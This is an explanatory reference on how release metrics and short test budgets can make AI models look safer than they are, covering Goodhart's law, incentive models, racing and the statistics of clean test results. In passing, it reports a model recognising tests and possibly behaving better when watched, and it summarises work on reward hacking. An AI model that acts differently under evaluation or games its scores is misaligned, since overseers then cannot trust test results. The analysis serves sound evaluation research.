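# How release and evaluation metrics can reward shortened safety testing

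## How a release metric can reward less testing

Developers test AI models before release to learn what the models can do and whether they cause harm. To decide whether the results are good enough, companies, outside testers and governments use metrics such as the share of tests a model passed, the share of attacks that succeeded, and the number of days left until launch. Many of these metrics look the same or better when testers do less testing.

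Suppose two teams test the same model for the same fault, such as giving dangerous instructions when a user asks indirectly. One team runs 100 trials in two days, and the other runs 3,000 in a month. If the model's true failure rate is one in a thousand, the quick team has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures, and the slow team about 5 percent. So the quick team will probably report a clean result and ship four weeks sooner, while the slow team will probably report a few failures and ask for time to fix them. A manager who compares the teams on days to launch and failures found will rank the quick team higher on both, even though it knows far less about the model.

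A release gate is a condition a system must meet before it goes into wider use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a series of gates, with one safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff and another before it reaches the public. The safety property is the fact about the system that testers want to establish, such as a rate of harmful answers below one in a thousand. Test effort is everything that goes into a test: days, number of trials, attempts per trial, computing budget, expert labour and review of the results. A release metric can reward less testing when the people who decide whether a system passes the gate see the metric but not the test effort behind it.

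### Three kinds of metric

Speed targets are the clearest case. If a company judges a release manager by days to launch, dropping any test improves the manager's score, regardless of what the test would have found. Review deadlines put similar pressure on reviewers. A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to share certain models with the government before release. The signed version gives the government up to 30 days with a model, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), while an earlier draft reportedly gave 90. A reviewer might finish on day 30 because they found a faster method or because they ran out of time, and a record of deadlines met would look the same either way.

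Outcome scores are harder to see through, because they do concern safety. They report how the tests came out and omit how much testing there was. Douglas Hoffman, a software quality consultant, gives an extreme case. In one company that Hoffman (2000), in *The Darker Side of Metrics*, describes, top management declared victory and released the product because 100 percent of the tests had passed. Four tests had run. The code was too incomplete for the other 5,768. (Hoffman altered details to hide the companies' identities, so these stories are illustrations, and nobody can check them.)

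The attack success rate, the share of attempts to draw harmful behaviour from a system that succeed, has a subtler version of the problem. Published rates often count something else, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out: the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked. The number of attempts then decides what the rate means. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds is

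1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1 percent and *K* at 392, that comes to 98 percent. The 392 comes from a real comparison in which researchers gave a new attack method 392 tries at each request and an older method one. The new method scored 89 percent and the older one 31 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Meta model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with no attack technique. They collected 50 answers per request and found a success rate of 83 percent, compared with 31 percent in an earlier study that used one answer per request. The randomness setting also differed, and perhaps the grading, so repetition may not explain the whole increase.

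Attack success rates rise with the number of attempts, so people who publish attacks have a reason to try more often, while a developer who needs a low rate to release a model can get one by trying less. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators choose the number of attempts beforehand and report the rate at several attempt limits. A plain failure rate, failures divided by trials, does not change on average when testers run fewer trials, but it varies more, which makes a perfect score by luck more likely.

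Counts of problems found can also reward less testing, because they fall when people stop looking. Hoffman describes companies that judged readiness by the ratio of defects found to defects fixed, and notes that teams could improve this ratio immediately by looking less for new defects. One manager publicly criticised anyone who had more than five defects reported in a module. After that, the project, which had 40 modules, never had more than 200 reported defects.

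US hospitals publish how many of their surgical patients develop blood clots in the veins, and a hospital that scans more patients finds more clots. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) used records of 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least ran 32 scans and reported 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 167 scans and 13.5 clots in the quarter that scanned most. These rates are adjusted for patients' risk, but such adjustments are never complete, and some hospitals may scan more because their patients do develop more clots. But hospitals with better quality scores also gave preventive treatment slightly more often and still had worse clot rates, which is hard to reconcile with the clot rate being a measure of good care.

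More checking is not always worthwhile, however. A review of studies on severe head injury, *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, reports a clot rate of 5.5 percent where doctors scanned only on suspicion, 15.1 percent in one group of patients with a scheduled scan, and 20.7 percent in another with two scans a week. Yet routine scanning has not reduced the number of clots that reach the lungs, so some of the extra findings may matter little. A low count after little checking is therefore compatible with both good and bad care, and a short list of faults in an AI model is similarly inconclusive.

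### Goodhart's law and its four variants

All three kinds of metric are cases of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. In release testing, dropping a test would be an example of the weak form if it improved the metric without changing the model. It would be an example of the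 strong form if the team would have used that test to find and fix a fault.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a measure and a goal breaks. The testing examples below are not from that paper.

The regressional variant comes from noise. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest score tends to favor lucky errors. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true pass rate of 95 percent, and releases the one that scores best. The winner will score about 98 percent on average after 100 trials per version, but about 95.6 percent after 3,000. The shorter test makes the chosen model look better even though nobody has done anything wrong.

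In the extremal variant, the relationship holds over the ordinary range and fails outside it. Among launches that take four to eight weeks, a short testing period may well indicate a sound model, because the testers found little that needed fixing. A company that favours the fastest launches for this reason will end up with some that took two days. Testing that short indicates only that the testers left things out.

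Causal failures happen when someone changes a metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a manager notices that sound software produces few defect reports, and tries to get fewer reports by cutting the hours spent looking for defects. The number of reports falls without any change in the software.

The adversarial variant needs another party whose aims differ from those of the person who set the metric. A developer that wants to launch on time can offer an outside tester a late start and a narrow scope, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can substantially influence both. With current models, the other party might also be the model under test. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested than its predecessor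 did. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a test that finds no problems is weak evidence about ordinary use, and more trials of the same kind will not fix this.

Only the adversarial variant involves anyone with a conflicting aim. The regressional and extremal variants require only selection, and the causal variant requires only a well-meant intervention by someone who misunderstands what drives the number. Even "adversarial" is a strong word for much of what happens. Hoffman's testers who held back defect reports did so to befriend developers under pressure, and Hoffman thinks most people in the trade are hard-working and well-intentioned. The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use. The objection has some force for release metrics, because the category covers both a team that hides a failure and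 a team that simply follows its bonus, which call for different remedies. The categories are still useful for showing that honest staff don't protect against the other three variants.

### Ways to shorten a test

A tester can save time by running fewer trials, making fewer attempts per trial, giving the model less compute, testing an earlier version, replacing expert review with automated review, or running several tests at once. Any of these can be a real gain in efficiency. Shortening is harmless if the tests still support the safety claim as well as they did before.

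The criterion compares the shortened test with the longer one, which may itself have been poor. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings. Passing the criterion means that shortening the test lost nothing, which doesn't prove that the model is safe.

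In the opening example, cutting the trials from 3,000 to 100 fails the criterion if the claim is a failure rate below one in a thousand. The cut would pass if the other 2,900 trials had been near-copies of the first 100. Reducing the number of attempts is harmful when the claim concerns an attacker who can ask many times, but not when it concerns a user who asks once.

Testers usually cap the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write while working on one task. A low cap saves money and time, but a model may then fail because it runs out of tokens, even if it is able to do the task. In a test for dangerous abilities, such a failure makes the model look safe. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 leading models on seven sets of tasks. For the five sets outside cybersecurity, they allowed 5 to 30 million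 tokens per attempt and let the models revise and resubmit their answers. Usual budgets range from 16,000 tokens on one medical test to about a million on a set of hard mathematics problems. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on the mathematics problems, on command-line computer tasks and on a broad expert exam. On the other sets, the extra tokens raised scores less.

This evidence suggests that cutting the budget is harmless where the curve has already flattened, but testers have to measure the curve to know where that is. Those measurements also go out of date, because newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones did. A cap that was generous last year may now hide much of what a model can do. Even these long runs give only a lower limit on what the models can do, because the researchers deliberately kept their elicitation (the work of bringing out a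 model's full abilities) simple.

Testers can begin before training ends by testing an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training. Whether the results apply to the final model depends on what changes afterwards. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI has maintained that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, while a former technical employee called the practice bad. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. A verdict based on the older checkpoint would have understated the newer one's capabilities. Starting early has no downside if testers also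 examine the final version, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. An extract from the company's account, discussed in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, mentions dangerous-capability tests on two partly trained snapshots and on the final one.

Automated review usually means that a second model grades the answers. It saves a great deal of expert time, and for tasks with a checkable answer it may lose nothing. For judgments of harm it adds errors of its own. If the true attack success rate is α, and the automated judge flags a share *t* of the real successes and a share *f* of the harmless answers, the measured rate will on average be

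*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example of two systems with the same true attack success rate, 50 percent, and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on both. The measured rate is 60 percent for the first system if the judge flags 90 percent of real successes (*t*) and 30 percent of harmless answers (*f*). It is 46 percent for the second if those figures are 76 and 16 percent. A release threshold of 50 percent would block the first system and allow the second. Experts can estimate *t* and *f* by checking a sample of the judge's decisions on each system, then correct for them, so automation need not weaken the claim if the budget keeps some expert time.

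Running tests side by side can shorten testing without reducing the number of trials. With enough machines, the quick team could have run its rival's 3,000 trials in two days. But side-by-side testing requires enough access to the model, and outside researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they reach the limit before they can finish a large test (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, July 2026). Some faults also take an unbroken stretch of time to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists faults involving long tasks, memory and large groups of models working together as hard to bring out in short periods. Running thirty one-day tests at once does not replace a single thirty-day test for such faults. Testing also often proceeds in rounds of testing, fixing and retesting, as Patricia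 Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR. If all the tests run at once and one leads to a fix, the others have examined a version of the model that won't be released.

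## Why people rewarded for speed test less: the economic models

The metrics described so far influence testing because someone's pay, promotion or market share depends on them. Economists model this as a relationship between a principal, who wants work of a certain quality, and an agent, who does the work and knows more about its quality. The agent may be a release team or a company that needs a regulator's approval. In most of these models, nobody lies, and people stop testing when they would lose more from another day of it than they would gain. The models differ mainly in what they count as losses and gains.

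### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one. Their leading example is schoolteaching. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers have a reason to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking. For a release team, speed is like the test scores because anyone can count the days to launch. A company may not learn for months, if ever, how carefully the team looked for faults.

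In the model, pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. If the company can measure speed (task 1) and cannot measure careful testing (task 2), the best bonus rate for speed is

(B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on speed and on testing is worth to the company. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly effort on a task becomes costly to the team as it does more of that task, and C₁₂ describes how work on one task affects the cost of the other. ρ is the team's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure of speed.

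Suppose the company can measure speed perfectly (σ² = 0) and each extra unit of effort is worth 1 on either task. If the tasks do not compete for the team's time, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus rate is 1. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best rate falls to 0.5, because the bonus draws some effort away from testing. If, with the same C₁₂ and C₂₂, effort on testing is worth twice as much as effort on speed, the best rate is zero.

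Home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this with an extreme case. In their model, a builder will work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus and does not mind how those hours are split between speed and care. A job done without care is worthless. A builder on a fixed wage splits the hours as the owner asks, but even a small bonus for speed leads the builder to spend every hour on speed, because care earns no bonus. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the builder does not mind risk. Commercial building contracts often include bonuses for speed, which fits the theory because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

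The all-or-nothing outcome depends on the builder's indifference. A tester who would hate to miss a serious fault will not drop all testing for a small bonus, so a gradual shift is more plausible. The paper also proposes keeping the bonus but separating the easily measured tasks and the others into two jobs, with strong incentives only in the first. A release manager could then earn a bonus for speed while the testers draw a fixed salary. This helps only if the manager cannot shorten the testers' work.

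### How many days a team will test

A small example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose a team chooses *t*, the number of days it will test before launch. Each day costs the team *b*, in wages, delayed revenue and impatient managers. Testing finds faults quickly at first and then more slowly, so the expected loss from a missed fault is *K*e^(−*t*/10), which starts at *K* and falls by about 63 percent every ten days. The team bears a share *r* of that loss, and users and the public bear the rest. The team's total cost is

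*bt* + *rK*e^(−*t*/10).

One more day costs *b* and saves the team about (*rK*/10)e^(−*t*/10). The team goes on testing while the saving is larger than the cost, and stops when the two are equal:

*t* = 10 ln(*rK*/10*b*).

If *rK* is no more than 10*b*, even the first day of testing is not worthwhile for the team, so *t* is zero. At the stopping point, the remaining expected loss is 10*b*/*r*. The following results use *K* = 100 and are rounded to whole days.

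| Share of the loss the team bears (*r*) | Cost of a day (*b*) | Days of testing (*t*) | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 7 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 7 | 50 |

A team tests for 23 days if it bears the whole loss, for 7 days if it bears a fifth, and not at all if it bears a tenth. If each day of testing costs society 1, then 23 days is also the best length for society as a whole.

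A launch bonus of 1 for each day saved raises *b* from 1 to 2. That takes about seven days off any test that was longer than a week. The fully exposed team still tests for 16 days, but the team with a fifth of the loss stops testing altogether. So the same bonus does the most damage where people already had little reason to test. Liability works in the opposite direction: doubling *r* adds about seven days. Only the ratio of *r* to *b* matters, so a company that doubles a team's liability and introduces the bonus at the same time ends up where it began. (A rule that fixes a minimum number of days would work without changing either.)

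Testing can also become shorter because it is more efficient. Suppose a better method finds faults twice as fast, so the loss falls as e^(−*t*/5). The fully exposed team now tests for 15 days instead of 23, and the remaining loss drops from 10 to 5. With the launch bonus and the old method, the same team tested for about as long, 16 days, but left a loss of 20.

The smooth curve is a simplification, because some faults appear only after a long unbroken run. For these faults, the early days of testing save almost nothing, so a team chooses between a long test and none. A modest bonus for speed can then lead it to skip the test.

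### Testing to someone else's standard

The party that runs the test often needs somebody else's approval. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant who pays for research and an evaluator who approves or rejects the product. Both start with the same belief about whether the product is good and see the results as they arrive. The applicant gains a fixed amount from approval whether or not the product is good, and so values evidence only as a way to get approval.

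Suppose the evaluator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 4 from approving a bad one. Approval then breaks even when the probability that the product is good is 80 percent. If the applicant can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops testing when the probability reaches 80 percent, because further results could only hurt its case. It gives up if the probability falls so low that the chance of approval no longer justifies the cost of more testing. If half of all products are good and testing is nearly free, the applicant wins approval for every good product and a quarter of the bad ones. One in five approved products is then bad, and the evaluator gains nothing on average from its approvals.

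An evaluator who can send the applicant back for more research will demand a higher probability that the product is good before approving it. Promising products then get more testing, but unpromising ones get less, because the applicant expects the research to take longer and cost more, and gives up sooner. For this reason, Henry and Ottaviani find that an evaluator who can commit to a standard in advance should set it somewhat lower than one who decides along the way. They also find that when research is expensive enough, society may do best by leaving the timing to the applicant, since a strict evaluator leads applicants to abandon too many good products.

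That last conclusion may not hold for AI, because in the model an applicant who gives up on testing also gives up on the product. A developer that can launch without anyone's approval may respond to a discouraging standard by dropping the test and launching anyway. The model's findings still hold if the applicant sees the test results privately and chooses which to disclose, but only if the evaluator knows how long the research lasted. For example, an evaluator who knows that a company tested for 30 days but reported on only 10 can draw conclusions from the 20 missing days.

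The approval standard also affects who applies. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that knows its drug does not work and can pay $10 million for a trial with a 5 percent chance of approving such a drug. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million and does not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and runs the trial. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and the trial detects effective drugs 80 percent of the time, 56 percent of the approved drugs will be useless. If the chance of a false approval were cut to 0.5 percent, the company would again expect to lose money on the trial.

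In general, an applicant has no financial reason to test a bad product if its chance of approval, multiplied by the value of approval, does not exceed the cost of the test. Bates and colleagues apply this condition to simplified versions of US drug regulation, with trials costing $50 million in total. If the regulator requires two successful trials, a placebo has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of approval, so testing one pays only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If one success out of two is enough, testing a placebo pays once approval is worth more than about $1 billion. The second rule is looser than the regulator's usual practice, though the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab won approval after only one of its two trials gave a significant result. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) add the applicant's choice of what to report. They find support in public drug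 approval data for their account of how the approval threshold affects the regulator's errors.

By this condition, the cost of testing deters AI developers much less. Suppose each trial costs $100 in the two tests from the start of this reference, where the model fails once in a thousand trials. The 100-trial test costs $10,000 and the model has about a 90 percent chance of a clean result, so a developer who knows about the fault gains from running the test whenever the launch is worth more than about $11,000. With 3,000 trials, the launch must be worth more than about $6 million. The longer test deters far better, but a major launch is worth much more than either amount. Deterring these developers would take a much lower chance of a false pass or a penalty for failures after release. Even then, it would work only on developers who know that their model is faulty, and many do not.

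An applicant may also watch the results and stop at a lucky moment. (The next section covers the statistics of repeated testing.) In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) work out which reward schemes still deter bad products when the applicant decides when to stop. They use a running score of the evidence, built so that a bad product's expected score is at most 1 no matter when the applicant stops. The chance that a bad product's score ever reaches a level *a* is then at most 1/*a*. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator can safely promise $1 billion for a score of 100, because a bad product would collect at most $10 million on average. It can also split the reward, for example by giving $400 million at a score of 50 and another $200 million at 100. Under such a scheme, a developer who tests longer gains only if the additional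 evidence is good, and one with a bad product can't expect to profit by waiting for a lucky result.

### When a rival tests less

Competition increases what a team loses by testing for another day, because a rival may launch first. In the release team example, if a rival doubles that loss, the team cuts its test from 23 days to 16. The rival can then respond to the shorter test by shortening its own.

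*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety choices in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

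Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting another team win, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

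*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent. Two teams take full precautions if their enmity is only 0.5.

In the two-team case, each team's cut to safety gives the other a reason to cut further. If one team is at full safety (1), the other's best reply is about 0.82, because a small cut gives it a good chance of winning at little risk. The first team's best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, and the replies continue through 0.62 and 0.57 towards 0.5. A team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, so they are worth less to it when a rival cuts precautions and becomes more likely to win. Neither team wants a 50 percent chance of disaster, and both would be better off if they had stayed at full safety.

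The model is crude because it assumes a single winner, whereas several AI companies sell competing models and release new ones every few months. But people in experiments do react to rivals roughly as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. They were more careful when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, so they still need to be confirmed.

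Evidence from real careers comes from structural biology, where scientists compete to be first to publish a protein's structure. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2024) used a public database that scores each structure on objective quality measures. They used facts known beforehand to predict how much attention each protein would attract, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted attention with those at the 10th. Structures at the 90th percentile were 60 percent more likely to be raced for, were finished over two months faster, and scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. Controlling for complexity made little difference, which suggests that the lower quality is not explained by important proteins being harder to solve. In the published version, Hill and Stein (2025) estimate that the work of improving on rushed structures has cost $1.5 to $8.8 billion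 since 1971. That later work made up most of the lost quality, but a fault in a released AI model may do harm before anyone has repeated the work.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two forces in the release-team example. Each AI company bears only part of the danger its speed adds (a low *r*) and gains from arriving first (a high *b*). In a scenario with three companies, they pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months under a common limit on research. Ending the contest for first place, while each company still bears only part of the danger, closes over 90 percent of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between these two cases. Averaged over both orders of removing the two forces, the share is 65 percent, or 44 percent in a scenario with less danger. Gan sets the strength of the contest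 so that the companies choose the assumed speed, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

The policy argument depends less on the economic models. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that the audits may reduce risk but will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

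### The same result for an AI agent

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to an AI system instead of an employee. The designers care about many qualities of the system's work, but their evaluation scores only some of them. The system has limited computing resources to divide among all the qualities. Wang and Huang assume it acts as if it weighted each scored quality by λ*v* + (1 − λ)*w* and each unscored quality by (1 − λ)*w*, where *w* is the quality's true importance, *v* is its weight in the score, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the score drives the system's behaviour.

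Wang and Huang prove that the system never puts more effort into an unscored quality than the designers would want, and usually puts in less. For example, suppose two qualities are equally important but only one is scored, λ is 0.5, *v* and *w* are 1, and results grow with the square root of effort. The designers would want effort split evenly, but the system puts 80 percent into the scored quality. They call this shortfall an inevitable result of finite evaluation, although much of it follows directly from the assumed weights.

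Their second result concerns systems that use many tools. Pairs of tools can interact, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Ten tools give up to 55 qualities and a hundred give up to 5,050. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. This is sound, but it does not follow that the distortion grows without bound, as they claim. If the square-root example is extended so that the evaluation scores one quality per tool, the value lost through misdirected effort is about 5 percent of the best achievable with ten tools and about 1 percent with a hundred. The loss is small because the few scored qualities can draw away only a small part of the total effort.

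The theory began with people, so the direction of the effect it predicts also applies to a company. A release team judged on launch dates and pass rates will put less effort into whatever those measures leave out. The calculation is not transferable, however, because it requires the weights *v*. Designers of an AI system can often read these from the program that assigns the scores, and so predict before release which qualities will suffer. Nobody can do this for a team of people, whose motives include friendships, ambitions and recent comments from their boss. Wang and Huang also leave reputation and learning over time out of their model. Besides improving the score, a company can move testing to another team or ask the testers what the metric misses.

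### Reputation, norms and repeated dealings

Companies do more testing that their customers cannot see than the simplest models predict, partly because they care about their reputation, which raises *r*. Suppose a team directly bears 0.2 of the loss from a missed fault, and would lose customers worth another 0.6 of it if outsiders traced the fault to poor testing. If outsiders trace half of such faults, *r* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the team tests for 16 days instead of 7. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a similar effect in its model of a race. With some probability, customers find out that a team ignored safety, and its product then earns nothing.

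The less likely a short test is to be discovered, the less concern for reputation discourages it, and a good pass rate can easily hide one. The damage to reputation also falls mostly on the company. A manager who collects a launch bonus in March may have changed jobs by the time a fault appears in September, so *r* can be high for the company but close to zero for the manager.

The multitask model already allows for professional norms. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some unmeasured work without a bonus, which is why a fixed wage can be best. In the protein data, some structures came from publicly funded groups whose mission was to cover a wide variety of proteins, and who cared less about publishing first. Hill and Stein found a weaker link between a protein's importance and the poor quality of its structure for these groups, which supports competition as the cause. It also suggests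 that norms offer limited protection, because the other scientists had presumably learned the same standards, and the quality of their work still fell where competition was strongest.

Repeated dealings could discourage companies from shortening tests if each expects its rivals to respond by shortening theirs, but the theoretical evidence is mixed. In the race model of *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), adding players who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move did not make the outcome safer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and once capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, either can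 happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that cuts back on safety can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that teams usually take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just adds pressure. Firms that compete repeatedly can use the same information to respond to a rival's cuts, and AI companies are closer to this case because they release models several times a year. But the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on the possibility of a disaster that would ruin both firms. An ordinary missed fault mainly hurts the developer and its users, and a competitor may even gain some of the developer's customers.

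## What a short test can and cannot prove

In the simplest safety tests, testers run trials and count the failures. How much such a test can prove depends heavily on the number of trials, and the relationship is easy to calculate.

### The chance of a clean result

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its uses, and each trial is an independent draw from those uses. One trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, two trials both pass with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* trials all pass with probability

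(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a model that fails once in a thousand uses, this gives the 90 and 5 percent chances of a clean result in the opening example, and a 59 percent chance for a test of 520 trials. If that failure rate is unacceptable, a clean result is a false certification, meaning the test finds no failures in a model that fails too often.

Testers do not know *p*, so they have to work backwards from the result. The usual method is to find the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

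*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When a model passes every trial in a test, the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the highest failure rate still compatible with that result. Beyond a few dozen trials, it is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. After 520 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 0.57 percent, so the model could still fail about 5,700 times in a million uses.

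| Trials | Chance of a clean result if the model fails once in 1,000 uses | Chance if it fails once in 10,000 uses | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 95% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 2.95% |
| 520 | 59% | 95% | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | about 0% | 5% | 0.01% |

(Some authors use a stricter, two-sided version. The formula in Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, replaces 0.05 with 0.025, which raises the bound for 520 trials to 0.71 percent.)

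A release gate that requires "no failures" is easiest to pass with the smallest test it permits. Each extra trial multiplies the chance of passing by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of failure per trial, so any model that ever fails is less likely to pass a longer test. If the gate sets no minimum, a single trial is enough, and if it requires 100, a team that wants to pass has no reason to run 101. A shorter test helps even a fairly good model. One that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 99 percent chance of passing with 100 trials, but only a 74 percent chance with 3,000.

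In the opening example, the slow team would typically find about three failures in its 3,000 trials, which gives an upper bound of 0.26 percent on the failure rate. The quick team finds no failures in 100 trials, which gives an upper bound of 2.95 percent, 11 times as high. Yet only the quick team passes a gate that requires no failures. Basing the gate on the upper bound would favour the slow team instead.

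### Retesting until the result is clean

A team that fails the gate can change something and try again. Suppose it can test up to five versions with 520 trials each, and that its changes have no effect, so every version fails on average once in a thousand uses. Each version has a 41 percent chance of showing at least one failure. If the results are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.41 to the fifth power, or about 1 percent. The team therefore has about a 99 percent chance of getting a test with no failures, and on average it needs fewer than two versions to get one. If the release record includes only that last test, it will show no failures in 520 trials.

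Longer tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. With 3,000 trials per version, the chance that at least one of five versions tests clean is still about 22 percent. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 4,600 trials per version.

This is the worst case, since fixing a model and retesting it is good practice when the fixes work. The assumption that the tests are independent is also doubtful if the team reuses the same prompts. Similar versions tend to fail on the same prompts, so a clean result by luck is less likely. But if the team trains the model on the prompts it failed, the next test will come out clean whether or not the model has improved elsewhere. Testing each version on new prompts prevents this.

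A running score like the one in the previous section's reward schemes also lets a team stop a test at any time without raising the chance of a false pass. The review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the score as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model fails at least once in a thousand uses. The score starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, a gain of about 0.09 percent, and each failure divides it by 10. A model that fails this often has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so a team can check the score after every trial and pass the model once it reaches 20.

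A model with no failures reaches 20 after about 3,300 trials, slightly more than the 3,000 of a fixed test. The approach saves trials when a model is bad. If a model fails three times in its first 300 trials, it would need nearly 11,000 more clean trials to reach 20, so the team may as well stop testing and fix it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to testers who choose their next questions based on earlier answers.

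The guarantee covers one model. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies such scores to language models, requires testers to finalize the model before they draw the test questions. A team with five versions needs a separate score for each, and the chance that at least one bad version reaches 20 could be as high as 25 percent. Raising the target score to 100 brings that maximum back to 5 percent.

### How much evidence a clean result carries

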